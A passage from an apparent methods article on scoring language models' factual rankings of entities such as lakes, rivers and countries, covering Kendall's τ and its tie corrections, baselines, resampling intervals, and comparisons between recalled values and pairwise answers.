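In the six-lake example, the model answered 13 of 15 questions correctly, which is an accuracy of 87%, or 0.73 on the scale of τ. Scoring its ranking is less simple because lakes A, B and C have four wins each. Ranking by wins leaves those three tied, followed by E, D and F. Of the 12 pairs that this ranking puts in some order, 11 are right and one (D and E) is wrong. Dividing 11 − 1 by all 15 pairs gives 0.667. This version, called τ-a, can never reach 1 when there are ties. Another version, τ-b, adjusts for them:

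τ-b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the two orderings. Here they are 3 and 0, so τ-b is 10/√(12 × 15), or 0.745.

To get a ranking without ties, the experimenter has to overrule one of the three answers in the circular triad. The last column gives Spearman's ρ, another common measure.

| Answer overruled | Ranking | Pairs in the right order | τ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
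| C above A | A, B, C, E, D, F | 14 of 15 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| A above B | B, C, A, E, D, F | 12 of 15 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| B above C | C, A, B, E, D, F | 12 of 15 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Each ranking contradicts one of the model's answers, so the answers give no reason to prefer the first. An experimenter who picks it because it looks right gives the model credit for knowledge it did not show. Software can make the same mistake unnoticed, because many programs leave tied items in the order of the input file. If that file lists the lakes from largest to smallest, every tie resolves in the model's favor. Any report of τ should therefore state the tie-breaking rule. Averaging over all orders of the tied lakes is a fair rule, and it gives 0.667, the same as τ-a.

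Spearman's ρ uses the difference d between an entity's positions in the two orderings. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Because ρ squares each item's displacement in rank, one large displacement counts for more than many small ones. If a model ranks 20 rivers correctly except that it puts the shortest one first, 19 of the 190 pairs are in the wrong order, τ is 0.80 and ρ is 0.71. If it instead reverses six separate runs of three neighboring rivers and swaps the remaining two, 19 pairs are still wrong and τ is still 0.80, but ρ is 0.96. So τ doesn't distinguish one badly misplaced river from slight confusion everywhere, and a ρ of 0.96 doesn't show that one pair in ten is wrong. Reporting both requires no extra data. Neither measure uses the values themselves, so swapping two neighbors has the same effect on the score whether their lengths differ by one kilometre or a thousand.

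### Good rankings from faulty answers

A ranking can be more accurate than the answers it is based on, because each entity's position depends on many answers and independent errors partly cancel. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of getting each comparison right, however close the two values are, and the experimenter compares every pair once and ranks the entities by number of wins. The table gives the approximate average result.

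| Entities | Answers right | Pairs in the right order after ranking | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 79% | 0.59 |
| 20 | 75% | 83% | 0.67 |
| 100 | 75% | 91% | 0.83 |

The model is equally unreliable in all three rows. Only the number of opponents per entity changes, so a higher τ on a larger set doesn't necessarily mean better knowledge.

Errors that come from a wrong value do not cancel out. When the model used 800 km² for lake F in every comparison, its ranking kept all four wrong answers. If the ranking is clearly more accurate than the answers when both are on the same scale, that is a sign that many of the errors were noise.

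Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) noticed this effect in an early study of factual rankings, *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*. They tested DeBERTa (100 million parameters), GPT-2 (124 million) and the larger MPT-7B. Their factual data included 69 lists of up to ten items each, mostly from Wikipedia, such as rivers by length and planets by size. They asked the models yes-or-no questions about whether one item had more of the property than another. The models tended to give whichever reply was more common in their training text, so the researchers subtracted each reply's average score before reading the answer. They ranked items by wins, broke ties with the scores, and discarded lists in which the true values tied.

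Stoehr and colleagues found a larger gap between pairwise accuracy and τ for pairwise methods than for the other methods they tried. They attributed this to fault tolerance, meaning that the aggregate ranking can still be right when some comparisons are wrong. The explanation is plausible, but with ten items the gain should be modest, as the first row of the table suggests, and accuracy and τ would differ anyway because they use different scales.

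Their scoring also counted a ranking and its exact reverse as the same, because the method they mainly wanted to test searches a model's internal activations for a ranking and cannot tell which end is the top. That method often beat direct questions in the two small models and did about as well or better in MPT-7B. Ignoring direction raises the average τ of a random ordering of ten items from 0 to about 0.2. Direction matters for a factual question, so a model that ranks rivers in exactly the reverse order should get a τ of −1.

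### What a high τ is worth

Country populations range from a few thousand people to more than a billion, so most pairs are easy to order. A model that places each of 200 countries in the correct tenth of the ranking, but orders the countries within each tenth at random, would have an average τ of 0.90. Only 1,900 of the 19,900 pairs lie within a tenth, and the model would get half of those right on average. Its average τ on the 20 countries in any single tenth would be 0.

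τ therefore depends on both the model and the set of entities. It can be used to compare two models on the same entities, but not to compare how well one model ranks countries by population with how well it ranks basketball players by height.

**Random orderings.** The simplest baseline is an ordering drawn at random, whose τ averages 0 with a standard deviation of

√( 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)) )

The standard deviation of τ across random orderings is 0.36 for six entities, 0.16 for 20 and 0.05 for 200. Of the 720 orderings of the six lakes, 49 have a τ of at least 0.60 and six have a τ of at least 0.87. A random ordering would score at least as well as the two worse rankings in the lake table about 7% of the time, and at least as well as the best one less than 1% of the time.

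**Ranking by fame.** When fame correlates with the attribute, a model that knows nothing about the attribute can beat chance by picking the entity it has read about more. To estimate the τ this strategy would reach, the experimenter can rank the entities by how often they appear in a large body of text and compute that ranking's τ. In the data of Chan and colleagues, the logarithms of countries' mentions and areas have a correlation r of 0.62. This corresponds to a τ of about 0.43, using τ = (2/π) arcsin r and assuming that the logarithms follow a joint normal distribution.

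The baseline also limits how much of a higher score fame can explain. A ranking by fame has a τ of 0.43, so it misorders about 29% of pairs. If a model's ranking has a τ of 0.90, it misorders only 5%. Fame alone cannot have produced that ranking, because the model must correctly order at least 24% of all pairs that fame misorders. With a τ of 0.60, that minimum drops to 9%, and the experimenter would need to look at the pairs that fame misorders.

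A model could beat both baselines by memorising comparisons from its training data, without recalling any values. Chan and colleagues note this possibility for their small models, which they trained partly on worked comparisons of the same entities they later tested.

### Countries by population, players by height

The highest published scores for factual rankings come from database research. *Access Paths for Efficient Ordering with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies how a database could use a language model to sort rows by a criterion written in ordinary words. The two factual tasks were to sort 200 National Basketball Association (NBA) players by height and 200 countries and regions by their 2020 population. The models saw the names without the populations. The latest version, from November 2026, tests Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 with minimal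 reasoning, so they answered almost immediately.

In the value-based methods, the model gives a number for each item, either one at a time or in small batches, and the program sorts the items by those numbers. In some versions, the model can search the web first. The comparison-based methods include quicksort. The program picks one item, has the model compare the others with it, splits them into a higher and a lower group, and repeats this within each group. Another version of quicksort decides each comparison by a majority of several votes. In two other methods, the model orders small batches and the program combines them.

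The table gives τ for leading methods on population. The last column converts it to the approximate number of misordered pairs out of 19,900.

| Model | Method | τ | Misordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | One at a time, with web search | 0.982 | 180 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | One at a time | 0.975 | 250 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | In batches, with web search | 0.969 | 310 |
| GPT-5 mini | One at a time, with web search | 0.996 | 40 |
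| GPT-5 mini | One at a time | 0.996 | 40 |
| GPT-5 mini | Quicksort with three votes | 0.990 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | One at a time, with web search | 0.98 | 200 |

These scores are high even for such a wide range of values. Placing each country in the correct block of five neighbors in the true ranking, then guessing the order within each block, would give an average score of 0.98. To reach 0.996, GPT-5 mini must have ordered most neighboring countries correctly, because guessing the order of each adjacent pair would produce about 100 errors. Fame cannot explain these results either.

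With web search, the model could look up the figures, so those results do not measure what it knows. GPT-5 mini's score, however, was the same to three decimal places with and without search. In an earlier version of the paper, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 405B scored almost the same without search, at 0.974 and 0.975. The second model is almost six times as large, so some of the remaining errors may come from something other than missing knowledge, such as differences between sources or years.

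On heights, asking about one player at a time with web search was the most accurate method for all three models. In the earlier experiments, GPT-4o did best with small batches of players and GPT-4o mini with single players. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the value-based methods did well on heights because the models had memorised the facts from sources such as Wikipedia. That would fit Lehmann and colleagues' finding that models often fail to use their own numbers when making comparisons.

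The study is weak evidence about recall-and-compare because it uses quicksort, which cannot reveal circular triads and has little protection against errors. Quicksort needs about 1,560 comparisons on average to sort 200 items, or 8% of all pairs, because it skips any pair whose order already follows from earlier answers. Suppose the first round compares every other country with the one in the middle of the ranking, and the model wrongly puts the smallest country above it. Even if every later comparison is correct, the smallest country finishes around 100th place, which lowers τ by 0.01. In a round robin, the same error would give that country one win in 199 comparisons and barely move it. The gap between 0.996 and 0.990 may therefore reflect the sorting procedure rather than the quality of the comparisons.

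The paper also doesn't print the value-based prompts for heights or populations, so the models may have given actual figures or scores on some scale. The only value-based prompt it prints asks for a score of how relevant a passage is to a search.

Scores on a scale usually work badly, so actual figures are more likely. In *Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators*, Su, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had three models rank records by criteria such as popularity, which have no single number to recall. They let the models reason in writing and compared four methods by τ.

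| Method | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Max | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list in one prompt | 0.937 | 0.884 | 0.865 |
| Every pair, ranked by wins | 0.907 | 0.892 | 0.914 |
| Quicksort | 0.881 | 0.884 | 0.871 |
| A score from 0 to 100 for each record | 0.658 | 0.588 | 0.706 |

Many scores were tied at values such as 80 and 90, so the order within each tie was arbitrary. Comparing every pair beat quicksort for all three models, but only by 0.01 to 0.04, and it cost six to nine times as much. Some gain is expected if aggregation corrects errors. Su and colleagues computed τ only for records that belonged in the top positions and that the model also placed there. Comparing every pair found between 91% and 93% of the records that belonged there, and the missing ones do not lower τ, so these values are not comparable with a τ over a whole list.

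### Equal, nearly equal and outdated values

Ties in the true values can prevent even a flawless ranking from reaching a τ of 1. The player heights came from openintro's *NBA Player heights from 2008-9*, which lists all 435 players in that season. Basketball statistics usually give heights in whole inches, so many players tie. If 200 players were spread evenly over 20 different heights, 900 of the 19,900 pairs would tie, and an uneven spread would produce more ties. A flawless ranking without ties would then have a τ-a of 0.955 and a τ-b of 0.977.

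Including tied pairs can also favor one method over another. A model that gives every height correctly in inches reproduces the ties and gets a τ-b of 1, while a sorting procedure has to put tied players in some order and cannot exceed 0.977. Leaving out the tied pairs gives both methods the same maximum score of 1.

Nearly equal values need similar treatment, because the reference source may have them in the wrong order. *Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models is Shaped by Human Language* (2026), which scores models' predictions about molecules, uses a "reliable-pair" τ with a threshold δ for this purpose. For factual comparisons, the experimenter can count only pairs whose values differ by more than, say, 10%. In the lake example, this removes the pair D and E, whose areas differ by 9%, and the ranking A, B, C, E, D, F then has a τ of 1.

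That perfect score shows the danger of a tolerance. Errors on close values no longer count, so any model that errs mainly on those will look better. The experimenter should choose the threshold before seeing the results, apply it to the baselines too, and report τ with and without it. If two reliable sources exist, comparing their orderings gives a more principled limit. If two census tables have a τ of 0.99 with each other, there is little point in asking whether a model at 0.985 is worse than one at 0.99.

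The order of a pair can change over time, so outdated values can reverse it. China had more people than India in 2020, but India has since overtaken it. Scoring the same ranking against tables from several years shows how much outdated values affect the score. If τ is highest for a year earlier than the one in the question, the model's figures are probably old. Pairs that change order between the years are best left out of the main score.

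### Intervals from resampled entities

A τ computed from 20 rivers would have been different with 20 other rivers. Each river appears in 19 of the 190 pairs, so one wrong length can affect all 19, and the pairs are not independent observations.

This is what happens when a model ranks 20 rivers correctly except for putting the shortest one first. Treating the pairs as independent gives τ = 0.80 a 95% interval of about 0.71 to 0.89. Resampling the rivers gives a much wider one:

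1. Draw 20 rivers at random from the 20, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep the answers about the drawn rivers, ignoring pairs that consist of a river and its own copy.
3. Fit the ranking again and compute its τ.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The misplaced river is missing from 36% of the draws, and τ is 1 in those draws. In about 6% of draws it appears three times, and τ falls to about 0.45. The interval runs from roughly 0.45 to 1. It is appropriately wide, because the data contain only one gross error, which is little evidence of how common such errors are among rivers in general.

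Resampling entities is appropriate when the set represents a larger one. If the set contains every entity of interest, such as all countries, the remaining uncertainty comes from variation in the model's answers. The experimenter can then keep the entities fixed and resample the answers within each pair, or resample the wordings if answers to the same wording tend to agree.

To compare a model with the fame baseline, the experimenter should compute both τ values on the same draw and take their difference, because a draw with many close values lowers both. With several attributes, the experimenter can also use a test from *Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models is Shaped by Human Language*. That test takes the difference between a model's τ and a conventional physics formula's τ for each molecule, then randomly flips the signs of these differences to see how large an average could arise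 if neither were better. Here, attributes replace molecules and the fame ranking replaces the formula. If neither ranking were better, the model would win on all ten attributes, or lose on all ten, about 0.2% of the time.

### Do the strengths follow the values?

A model could order rivers correctly without having any idea how much longer one is than another. The strengths from the Bradley–Terry model allow a test of this. The experimenter fits a line through the log-strengths θ and the logarithms of the true values v:

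θ = a + b ln v

If the line fits, the odds that the model puts X above Y are (v_X/v_Y)^b, and b measures how finely the model tells values apart. With a b of 2, the model picks the longer of two rivers 80% of the time when one is twice as long as the other. With a b of 10, it picks the longer river 72% of the time when the difference is only 10%. The logarithm is the natural scale if errors grow in proportion to the value, for example if the model misremembers lengths by some percentage. If errors were a fixed number of kilometres, the strengths would follow the plain values instead, so both scales are worth fitting.

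Strengths that reflect only the order of the lakes will also correlate with the logarithms of their areas, so a high correlation doesn't show that the strengths track area itself. Uneven gaps between neighbors make it possible to tell the two cases apart. The table gives the predicted preferences for the six lakes if a model's strengths follow the logarithm of area, with b = 4, and if they rise by the same amount with every rank.

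| Comparison | Ratio of true areas | Strengths follow area | Strengths follow rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.29 | 73% | 75% |
| B over C | 1.17 | 65% | 75% |
| C over D | 1.71 | 90% | 75% |
| D over E | 1.09 | 59% | 75% |
| E over F | 3.20 | 99% | 75% |

The experimenter can fit both versions to some of the entities and see which better predicts the answers about the rest. Like any use of the distances between strengths, this requires answer probabilities or many samples per pair. Pairs of close neighbors are the most informative, because preferences between distant entities are nearly certain, and 99.9% is hard to distinguish from 99.99% even though the two imply very different gaps in strength.

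Adding the logarithm of each entity's mentions, m, to the equation tests for fame at the same time:

θ = a + b ln v + c ln m

If c is clearly positive, famous entities rank higher than their true values warrant. The estimate of c is less precise when fame and true value are correlated. With a correlation of 0.62, as for country areas, the standard errors of b and c are about 27% larger than they would be with no correlation. A positive c could mean that the model relies on fame when it compares entities, or that it recalls values that are too large for famous entities and compares those values correctly. The true values alone can't show which explanation is right.

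## Comparing the ranking with the values the model recalls

If famous rivers rank higher than their true lengths warrant, the model may be favoring fame when it compares rivers, or it may recall famous rivers as longer than they are. To tell which, the experimenter needs the lengths that the model itself gives.

### Asking for one value at a time

Each recall question should ask about one entity in a new conversation. If a model has just picked the Danube over the Rhine as the longer river, it may give two lengths that fit that answer, and the match would not be evidence of how it made the choice.

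Other numbers in the conversation can also shift the answer. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, placed several questions and their answers before the test question. The larger the example answers were on average, the larger the model's own answer tended to be, even after controlling for the true value. The effect grew with the number of examples and was stronger in the smaller of the four models they tested. If an experimenter asks for twenty river lengths in one conversation, the later answers will probably depend on the earlier ones.

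The question should state the unit and use the same definition and year as the comparison question. Some answers will still contain several numbers, such as a range or a figure with its date. The experimenter needs a rule for these that does not use the true value, for example taking the midpoint of a range.

Asking for a value in several wordings shows how stable the model's recall is. Lehmann and colleagues used three wordings for each attribute and kept the number the model gave with the most confidence, measured by the probabilities of its own words. Taking the median of all the answers is a simple alternative that stops one odd figure from deciding the order.

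To measure the spread, they divided the standard deviation of the three answers by their mean. Answers of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 give 0.41. They counted a missing answer as zero, so two answers of 1,000 and one refusal give 0.71, even though the two numbers are identical. Reporting refusals separately is clearer. The standard deviation of the logarithms is also more useful, because readers can compare it directly with the ratio between two entities' values. A standard deviation of 0.1 means that the answers typically vary by about 10%.

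Models often round, so some recalled values will tie. If a model gives 20,000 students for each of two universities, those values don't predict which one it will choose when comparing them. The experimenter should leave such pairs out when calculating internal agreement and report how many were left out.

Recall requires relatively few questions because their number grows with the number of entities rather than the number of pairs. For 20 entities, sampling each of three wordings ten times takes 600 questions, compared with 2,280 for a round robin with twelve questions per pair.

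### Inherited errors and comparison errors

With both kinds of answer, the experimenter can sort the pairs by whether the recalled values are in the right order and whether the pairwise answer follows them. The six invented lakes give this table:

| | Answer follows the recalled areas | Answer contradicts the recalled areas |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled areas in the right order | 13 pairs, all answered correctly | 1 pair (A and C), answered wrongly |
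| Recalled areas in the wrong order | 1 pair (D and E), answered wrongly | No pairs |

The mistake about D and E is an inherited error, because the model recalls their values in the wrong order and answers accordingly. The mistake about A and C is a comparison error, because the model recalls their values in the right order but still answers wrongly. The empty cell would contain pairs that the model answers correctly despite recalling their values in the wrong order.

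The recalled values order 14 of the 15 pairs correctly, internal agreement is also 14/15, and pairwise accuracy is 13/15. The ranking by wins has A, B and C tied, followed by E, D and F. It agrees with the recalled ordering on all 12 pairs that it does not tie, which gives a τ-b of 0.89. Its τ-b with the true ordering is 0.75. The three-way tie hides the comparison error, so finding such errors requires the pairwise answers as well as the ranking.

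A study that reports only the three overall shares still allows a reader to recover the whole table. Let k be the share of pairs that recall orders correctly, c the internal agreement and p the pairwise accuracy. Pairs with correct recall and an answer that follows it count towards all three shares, while every other pair counts towards exactly one. The share of pairs in the top left cell is therefore

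(k + c + p − 1) / 2

Suppose k is 80%, c is 70% and p is 65%. The top left cell then contains 57.5% of pairs. Subtracting this from k, c and p leaves 22.5% comparison errors, 12.5% inherited errors and 7.5% correct answers despite wrong recall. If the model always followed its recalled values, it would avoid all the comparison errors but lose the correct answers despite wrong recall, so its accuracy would rise by 15 percentage points. The calculation requires all three shares to cover the same pairs, without ties.

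The pairs with wrong recall are the most informative about the recall-and-compare hypothesis. In this example they make up 20% of all pairs, and the model follows its wrong values in 62.5% of them. If the model instead used a separate method that was right on most of those pairs, it would follow the wrong values less than half the time.

### Ten attributes, ten models

Lehmann and colleagues made the most thorough published comparison of recalled values and direct answers. They chose the entities with the most page views from Wikidata, an open database, and took their values from it too. The table shows the attributes and how often the more famous entity, judged by page views, also had the larger value. The results in the last two columns are explained below.

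| Attribute | Entities | More famous entity is larger | Cues predict OLMo2-7B | Cues predict Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic number | 118 | 24% | 72% | 75% |
| Building height | 1,000 | 50% | 71% | 64% |
| City population | 1,000 | 63% | 75% | 68% |
| Country population | 196 | 68% | 81% | 70% |
| Mountain elevation | 997 | 56% | 65% | 64% |
| Social media followers | 999 | 58% | 80% | 60% |
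| Pepper heat | 45 | 61% | 63% | 57% |
| River length | 999 | 61% | 67% | 65% |
| Stadium capacity | 999 | 65% | 62% | 69% |
| University enrolment | 1,000 | 61% | 62% | 62% |

Averaged over the attributes, the recalled values put pairs in the right order considerably more often than the direct answers did. The smallest models' direct answers were barely better than guesses. Direct answers became more accurate with model size, but recalled values did not always. The values recalled by Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B ordered pairs more accurately than those recalled by much larger models, although the two models' direct answers were less accurate. This comparison is less certain for Llama3-8B because it gave no usable number for 11.4% of recall questions on average, and for 47.6% on one attribute. If these questions were mostly about obscure entities, the remaining pairs were easier.

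In the balanced subset, where each cue and the model's own numbers pointed to the right answer half the time, position had the largest effect. Qwen3-1.7B was about 1.9 times as likely to be right when the correct entity was in its preferred position, which would mean 66% versus 34% if half its answers were right overall. Word associations (how close an entity's name is to words such as "longest") had the smallest effect, with a ratio of about 1.05 to 1.15, and fame fell in between. Correct recall reached a ratio of about 1.5 in the largest models.

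The subset was much smaller than the full data for some attributes. For country populations, it contained between 77 and 288 of roughly 4,700 answers, depending on the model. For four of the models it contained 90, which cannot be divided into 16 equal groups, so those subsets were not perfectly balanced. For university enrolment, it contained at least 2,800 answers for every model.

The ratio for correct recall can be above 1 even if the model doesn't use its recalled values, because the subset is not balanced for the true value gap. Pairs with very different values are easier both to recall in the right order and to answer by any other method. Suppose a model ignores its recalled values, always answers distant pairs correctly and guesses on close ones. If 75% of the pairs with correct recall are distant, but only 25% of those with wrong recall are, its accuracy will be 87.5% on the first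 group and 62.5% on the second, a ratio of 1.4.

Accuracy on the pairs with wrong recall would be a better test than the ratio, because a ratio of 1.5 could mean 90% with correct recall and 60% with wrong recall, or 72% and 48%. If accuracy with wrong recall were clearly below 50%, difficulty could not explain it, since difficulty can lower accuracy to chance but not below it. The three measured cues could not explain it either, because the subset balances them.

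**Predicting answers from surface cues.** Lehmann and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to predict each model's choices from position, fame and word associations. Its average accuracy was 59% to 60% for the two models with about 1 billion parameters, 66% to 70% for those with 1.7 to 8 billion, and 64% to 65% for the three largest. The regression predicted the smallest models' choices better than their own recalled values did. For larger models, the recalled values predicted choices better, although the regression remained competitive.

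These percentages overstate how much the larger models rely on cues. The cues correlate with the truth, so even a model that answered every question correctly would look predictable. The less famous element has the higher atomic number in 76% of pairs, so a regression that learned this rule would predict 76% of the correct answers. The regression predicted 75% of Qwen3-32B's answers. Across all ten attributes, fame alone would predict about 62% of the correct answers, only slightly less than the 65% for Qwen3-32B. OLMo2-7B's percentages are much further above what correct answers would produce, at 81% versus 68% on countries and 80% versus 58% on followers.

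The comparison between cues and recalled values is also uneven. The researchers fitted the cue regression to the model's choices, including its preference for one position, but they used the recalled values to predict the choices without any fitting. If a model compared its recalled values but also favoured the first name, this comparison would understate how much it relied on those values. Adding the recalled values to the regression, alongside position, would be fairer.

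When the recalled values and the surface cues predicted different answers, the 1-billion-parameter models more often chose the answer predicted by the cues, while the larger models more often chose the one predicted by the recalled values. When both predicted the same answer, the model's choice was ambiguous because it fit either explanation. The researchers therefore asked again with the names swapped, which changes their position but not their fame or word associations. In large models such as OLMo2-32B, about half of these pairs remained ambiguous. In another 30% or so, the model kept its answer although the cues now predicted the opposite. OLMo2-7B often changed its answer when the positions changed.

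Larger models' answers followed their recalled values mainly when those values were far apart. In the 32-billion-parameter models, the gap between recalled values was about 0.79 standard deviations larger, on a logarithmic scale, in pairs where the answer followed the values than in pairs where it followed the cues. In the smallest models, the difference was only about 0.04. When answers followed the cues, the recalled values also tended to be less accurate and to vary more between wordings. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models choose more sensibly between relying on recalled values and relying on cues.

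However, a model with only one strategy could produce the same pattern. Suppose it always compares two recalled values, but each value varies by about 10% from one question to the next. Its answer will contradict the usual order of two rivers about 25% of the time when their usual values differ by 10%, and about 0.2% of the time when they differ by 50%. Contradictions will therefore be concentrated among pairs with close and unstable values, and some will match the surface cues by chance. The relationship with distance is thus not evidence that the models select a strategy, although the position effects in the balanced subset are evidence that cues matter.

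The three Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before answering. Allowing them up to 1,024 tokens to do so raised pairwise accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points and internal agreement by almost the same amount. The effects of position, fame and word associations became negligible in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models, but position still had a large effect in the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

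Internal agreement remained well below 100%. In a sample of the written reasoning, the researchers found that the model sometimes seemed to decide first and then produce numbers to justify its choice. Other answers contained no reasoning or ran out of space. Sometimes the model gave different numbers than it had when asked about each entity alone.

### The number parser and the city question

Two details of the method could affect the main result, that recalled values are more accurate than direct answers. First, when a reply contained several numbers, the researchers kept the one closest to the truth. They did this because some replies also mentioned a year or several units, but the rule can make an uninformative answer count as correct.

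Suppose university X has 33,000 students and university Y has 27,000, and the model answers "25,000 to 35,000" for both. The program records 35,000 for X and 25,000 for Y, which is the right order, even though the model gave identical answers. If this happened in 10% of pairs, recall would appear correct in all of them, while a coin toss would be right in half. This would inflate recall's accuracy by 5 percentage points. The rule cannot help the direct answers, so it can only widen the gap in favor of recall.

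Replacing the model's number could raise or lower internal agreement. If the model uses a wrong number in the comparison and the program replaces it with a better one, an inherited error will look like a comparison error, and agreement will fall. If the direct answer is right for some other reason, the replacement will make the two agree. The instruction to answer as briefly as possible should have limited the number of replies with more than one number, but the study does not report how many there were. Restricting the analysis to replies with a single number would settle the question.

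A second problem is that, for cities, only the recall questions specified the metropolitan area. The study gives Palermo's true population as about 674,000, which is roughly that of the city without its surroundings, so a model that correctly gave metropolitan figures would sometimes get the order wrong. This probably makes recall look less accurate than it was, and the models less consistent. Only one of the ten attributes has this problem, so even if it lowered agreement on cities by 10 percentage points, the average over all attributes would fall by just one.

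The two problems therefore mostly push the gap between recall and direct answers in opposite directions, and the parser is the more serious problem because it affects every attribute. But El-Shangiti and colleagues found a similar gap without choosing among several numbers. They asked Llama3-8B for people's birth years and kept only the people whose years it gave correctly. The model then compared pairs of these people with 50% to 75.6% accuracy, depending on which of ten wordings the question used. All the models in both studies are fairly small and date from 2025 or earlier. For GPT-5 mini, the gap between value-based and comparison-based rankings of countries by population was tiny, with a τ of 0.996 against 0.990.

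### When the two kinds of answer agree

Recall-and-compare predicts high internal agreement, but other causes can produce it too. The model's comparisons and recalled values will usually agree if both are usually right. Agreement on wrong values is better evidence for recall-and-compare, but fame could also cause it. A model with little information about stadiums might give the more famous of two stadiums a larger capacity when asked for numbers, and also pick that stadium when asked which is larger.

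In the most useful pairs, the recalled values are in the wrong order and the entity with the larger recalled value is the less famous one. If D is more famous than E in the lake example, the true areas and fame both point to D, and only the recalled areas predict the model's choice of E. If the model still chooses E when the names are swapped, position doesn't explain the choice either.

Such pairs are rare. If the model recalls the wrong order for 10% of pairs, and half of those wrong orders go against fame, one group of 20 entities will provide only nine or ten useful pairs, while 50 separate groups of 20 will provide about 475. Chan and colleagues report that OLMo-2 32B, at the last checkpoint of its main training stage, answered 9.1% of country-area pairs wrongly regardless of which country was named first. Neither position nor random guessing explains most of those errors, but a researcher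 would need the areas the model recalls to tell whether the errors come from wrong recall or from a preference for famous countries.

The experimenter can also put the recalled values r into the regression for the log-strengths θ from the Bradley–Terry model, together with the number of mentions m:

θ = a + b ln r + c ln m

If fame affects the ranking only by distorting recall, c should be close to zero once r is included. A positive c suggests that fame also affects comparisons in another way, but it could instead result from noise in r. A noisy r doesn't fully capture the value the model usually recalls, and fame may correlate with the part it misses. Averaging many recall answers reduces this noise.

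Counting mentions requires access to the training text, which most developers do not publish. Mozafari and colleagues also asked the model to rate each entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000, averaging three answers. Such a score could replace the count.

Even if c is zero, the model may not retrieve a number when it makes a comparison. It could compare rough representations of the rivers' sizes and convert them into numbers only when asked for them. Chan and colleagues showed that a model can learn to compare without being taught any numbers for the task. They trained a small model on ordinary text and on sentences that stated which of two countries was larger, without giving the areas. The true areas predicted its choices about as well for pairs missing from those sentences as for pairs in them. The model had therefore learned something about each country that it could use in new comparisons,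 rather than just memorising the answers, and this need not have been a figure that it could state.

### When they disagree

The values a model recalls can vary between questions, so low internal agreement does not necessarily refute recall-and-compare. Three examples from the written reasoning in Lehmann and colleagues show this variation. The two numbers in each cell are in the same order as the names.

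| Entities and model | True values | Asked separately | In the written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Davis and Grand Colombier, in metres (Qwen3-32B) | 979 and 1,534 | 2,160 and 1,686 | 1,482 and 1,547 |
| Breg and Krka rivers, in km (Qwen3-32B) | 49 and 73 | 120 and 76 | about 30 and 70 |
| Dragon's Breath and Trinidad Scorpion Butch T peppers, in millions of Scoville units (Qwen3-8B) | 2.48 and 1.46 | 1.00 and 1.40 | 2.5 and 1.4 |

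In all three examples, the model's final answer was correct but contradicted the values it gave separately. Each answer therefore counts against internal agreement, even though it matches the numbers in the model's reasoning. The examples do not show how common such cases are, or whether the numbers determined the answers.

The experimenter can estimate how much disagreement unstable recall would produce by collecting two independent sets of recalled values and counting how often they order a pair the same way. Suppose again that recalled values vary by about 10%, and that the usual values for two rivers differ by 10%. Each set has a 75% chance of matching the usual order. The two sets agree if both match it or neither does, which happens 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of the time. A model that retrieved new values for each comparison would therefore agree with a single set only 62.5% of the time.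 Comparing its choices with the median of many recalled values instead would raise the expected agreement to 75%.

If internal agreement is about as high as the agreement between two sets of recalled values, the disagreements are not evidence against recall-and-compare. If it is much lower, something else affects the comparisons, or naming two entities changes what the model retrieves. The two sets of recalled values need to come from sampled answers, because repeating a greedy answer would make recall look perfectly stable. Without sampling, rewording the questions still gives some idea of how much the recalled values vary.

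The number a model states may also be less accurate than the information it has stored. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, fitted a simple linear model to the internal activations of open language models to estimate figures such as counties' unemployment rates and firms' total assets. These estimates were more accurate than the numbers the language models stated, and a few dozen known values were enough to fit the linear model. If a comparison draws on this better information, it could be right even when the stated values are in the wrong order. This cannot explain the main result of Lehmann and colleagues, where the stated values were more accurate than the comparisons.

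### Evidence from inside the models

Experiments on a model's activations can test whether changing a stored value changes the comparison, which can't be tested from the model's answers alone. El-Shangiti and colleagues tried this in 2024 with questions such as whether Cristiano Ronaldo was born before Lionel Messi. Pushing the activations for the second name along a direction related to birth year changed more answers than a random push did. The effect occurred only in roughly the first half of the model's layers, the successive steps in which it processes text. This would make sense if the model had already used the information by the later layers.

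They estimated the direction only from comparisons that the model had answered correctly, so the experiment reveals little about cases where a model does not use its own values. They also tested only birth years, death years and latitudes, and a model's activations may preserve the order of other attributes less well. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) examined several language models as they gave birth years and populations. In one of them, Llamba 3.1 8B, a score for how well the activations preserved the order of the values was 0.84 for birth years but only 0.63 for populations, perhaps because population figures depend more on date and context.

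The direction for one attribute may also carry information about others. Takagi and colleagues fitted a separate direction for each of several attributes and tested it on the rest. The direction fitted to the year people started work predicted their birth years better than the direction fitted to birth years did. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction for geographical area also contained a good deal of information about population. Pushing along it could therefore change more than the model's value for area. They did not test fame, but an experimenter would need to check that the push leaves fame unchanged before concluding that the attribute itself caused the effect.

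A model can also answer a comparison incorrectly even when its activations contain the information needed to answer correctly. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) gave models two numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, and asked which was larger. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 50% to 70% of the questions correctly. A linear classifier trained on their activations identified the larger number in 93.5% to 98.9% of cases. Two of the models almost always named the second number.

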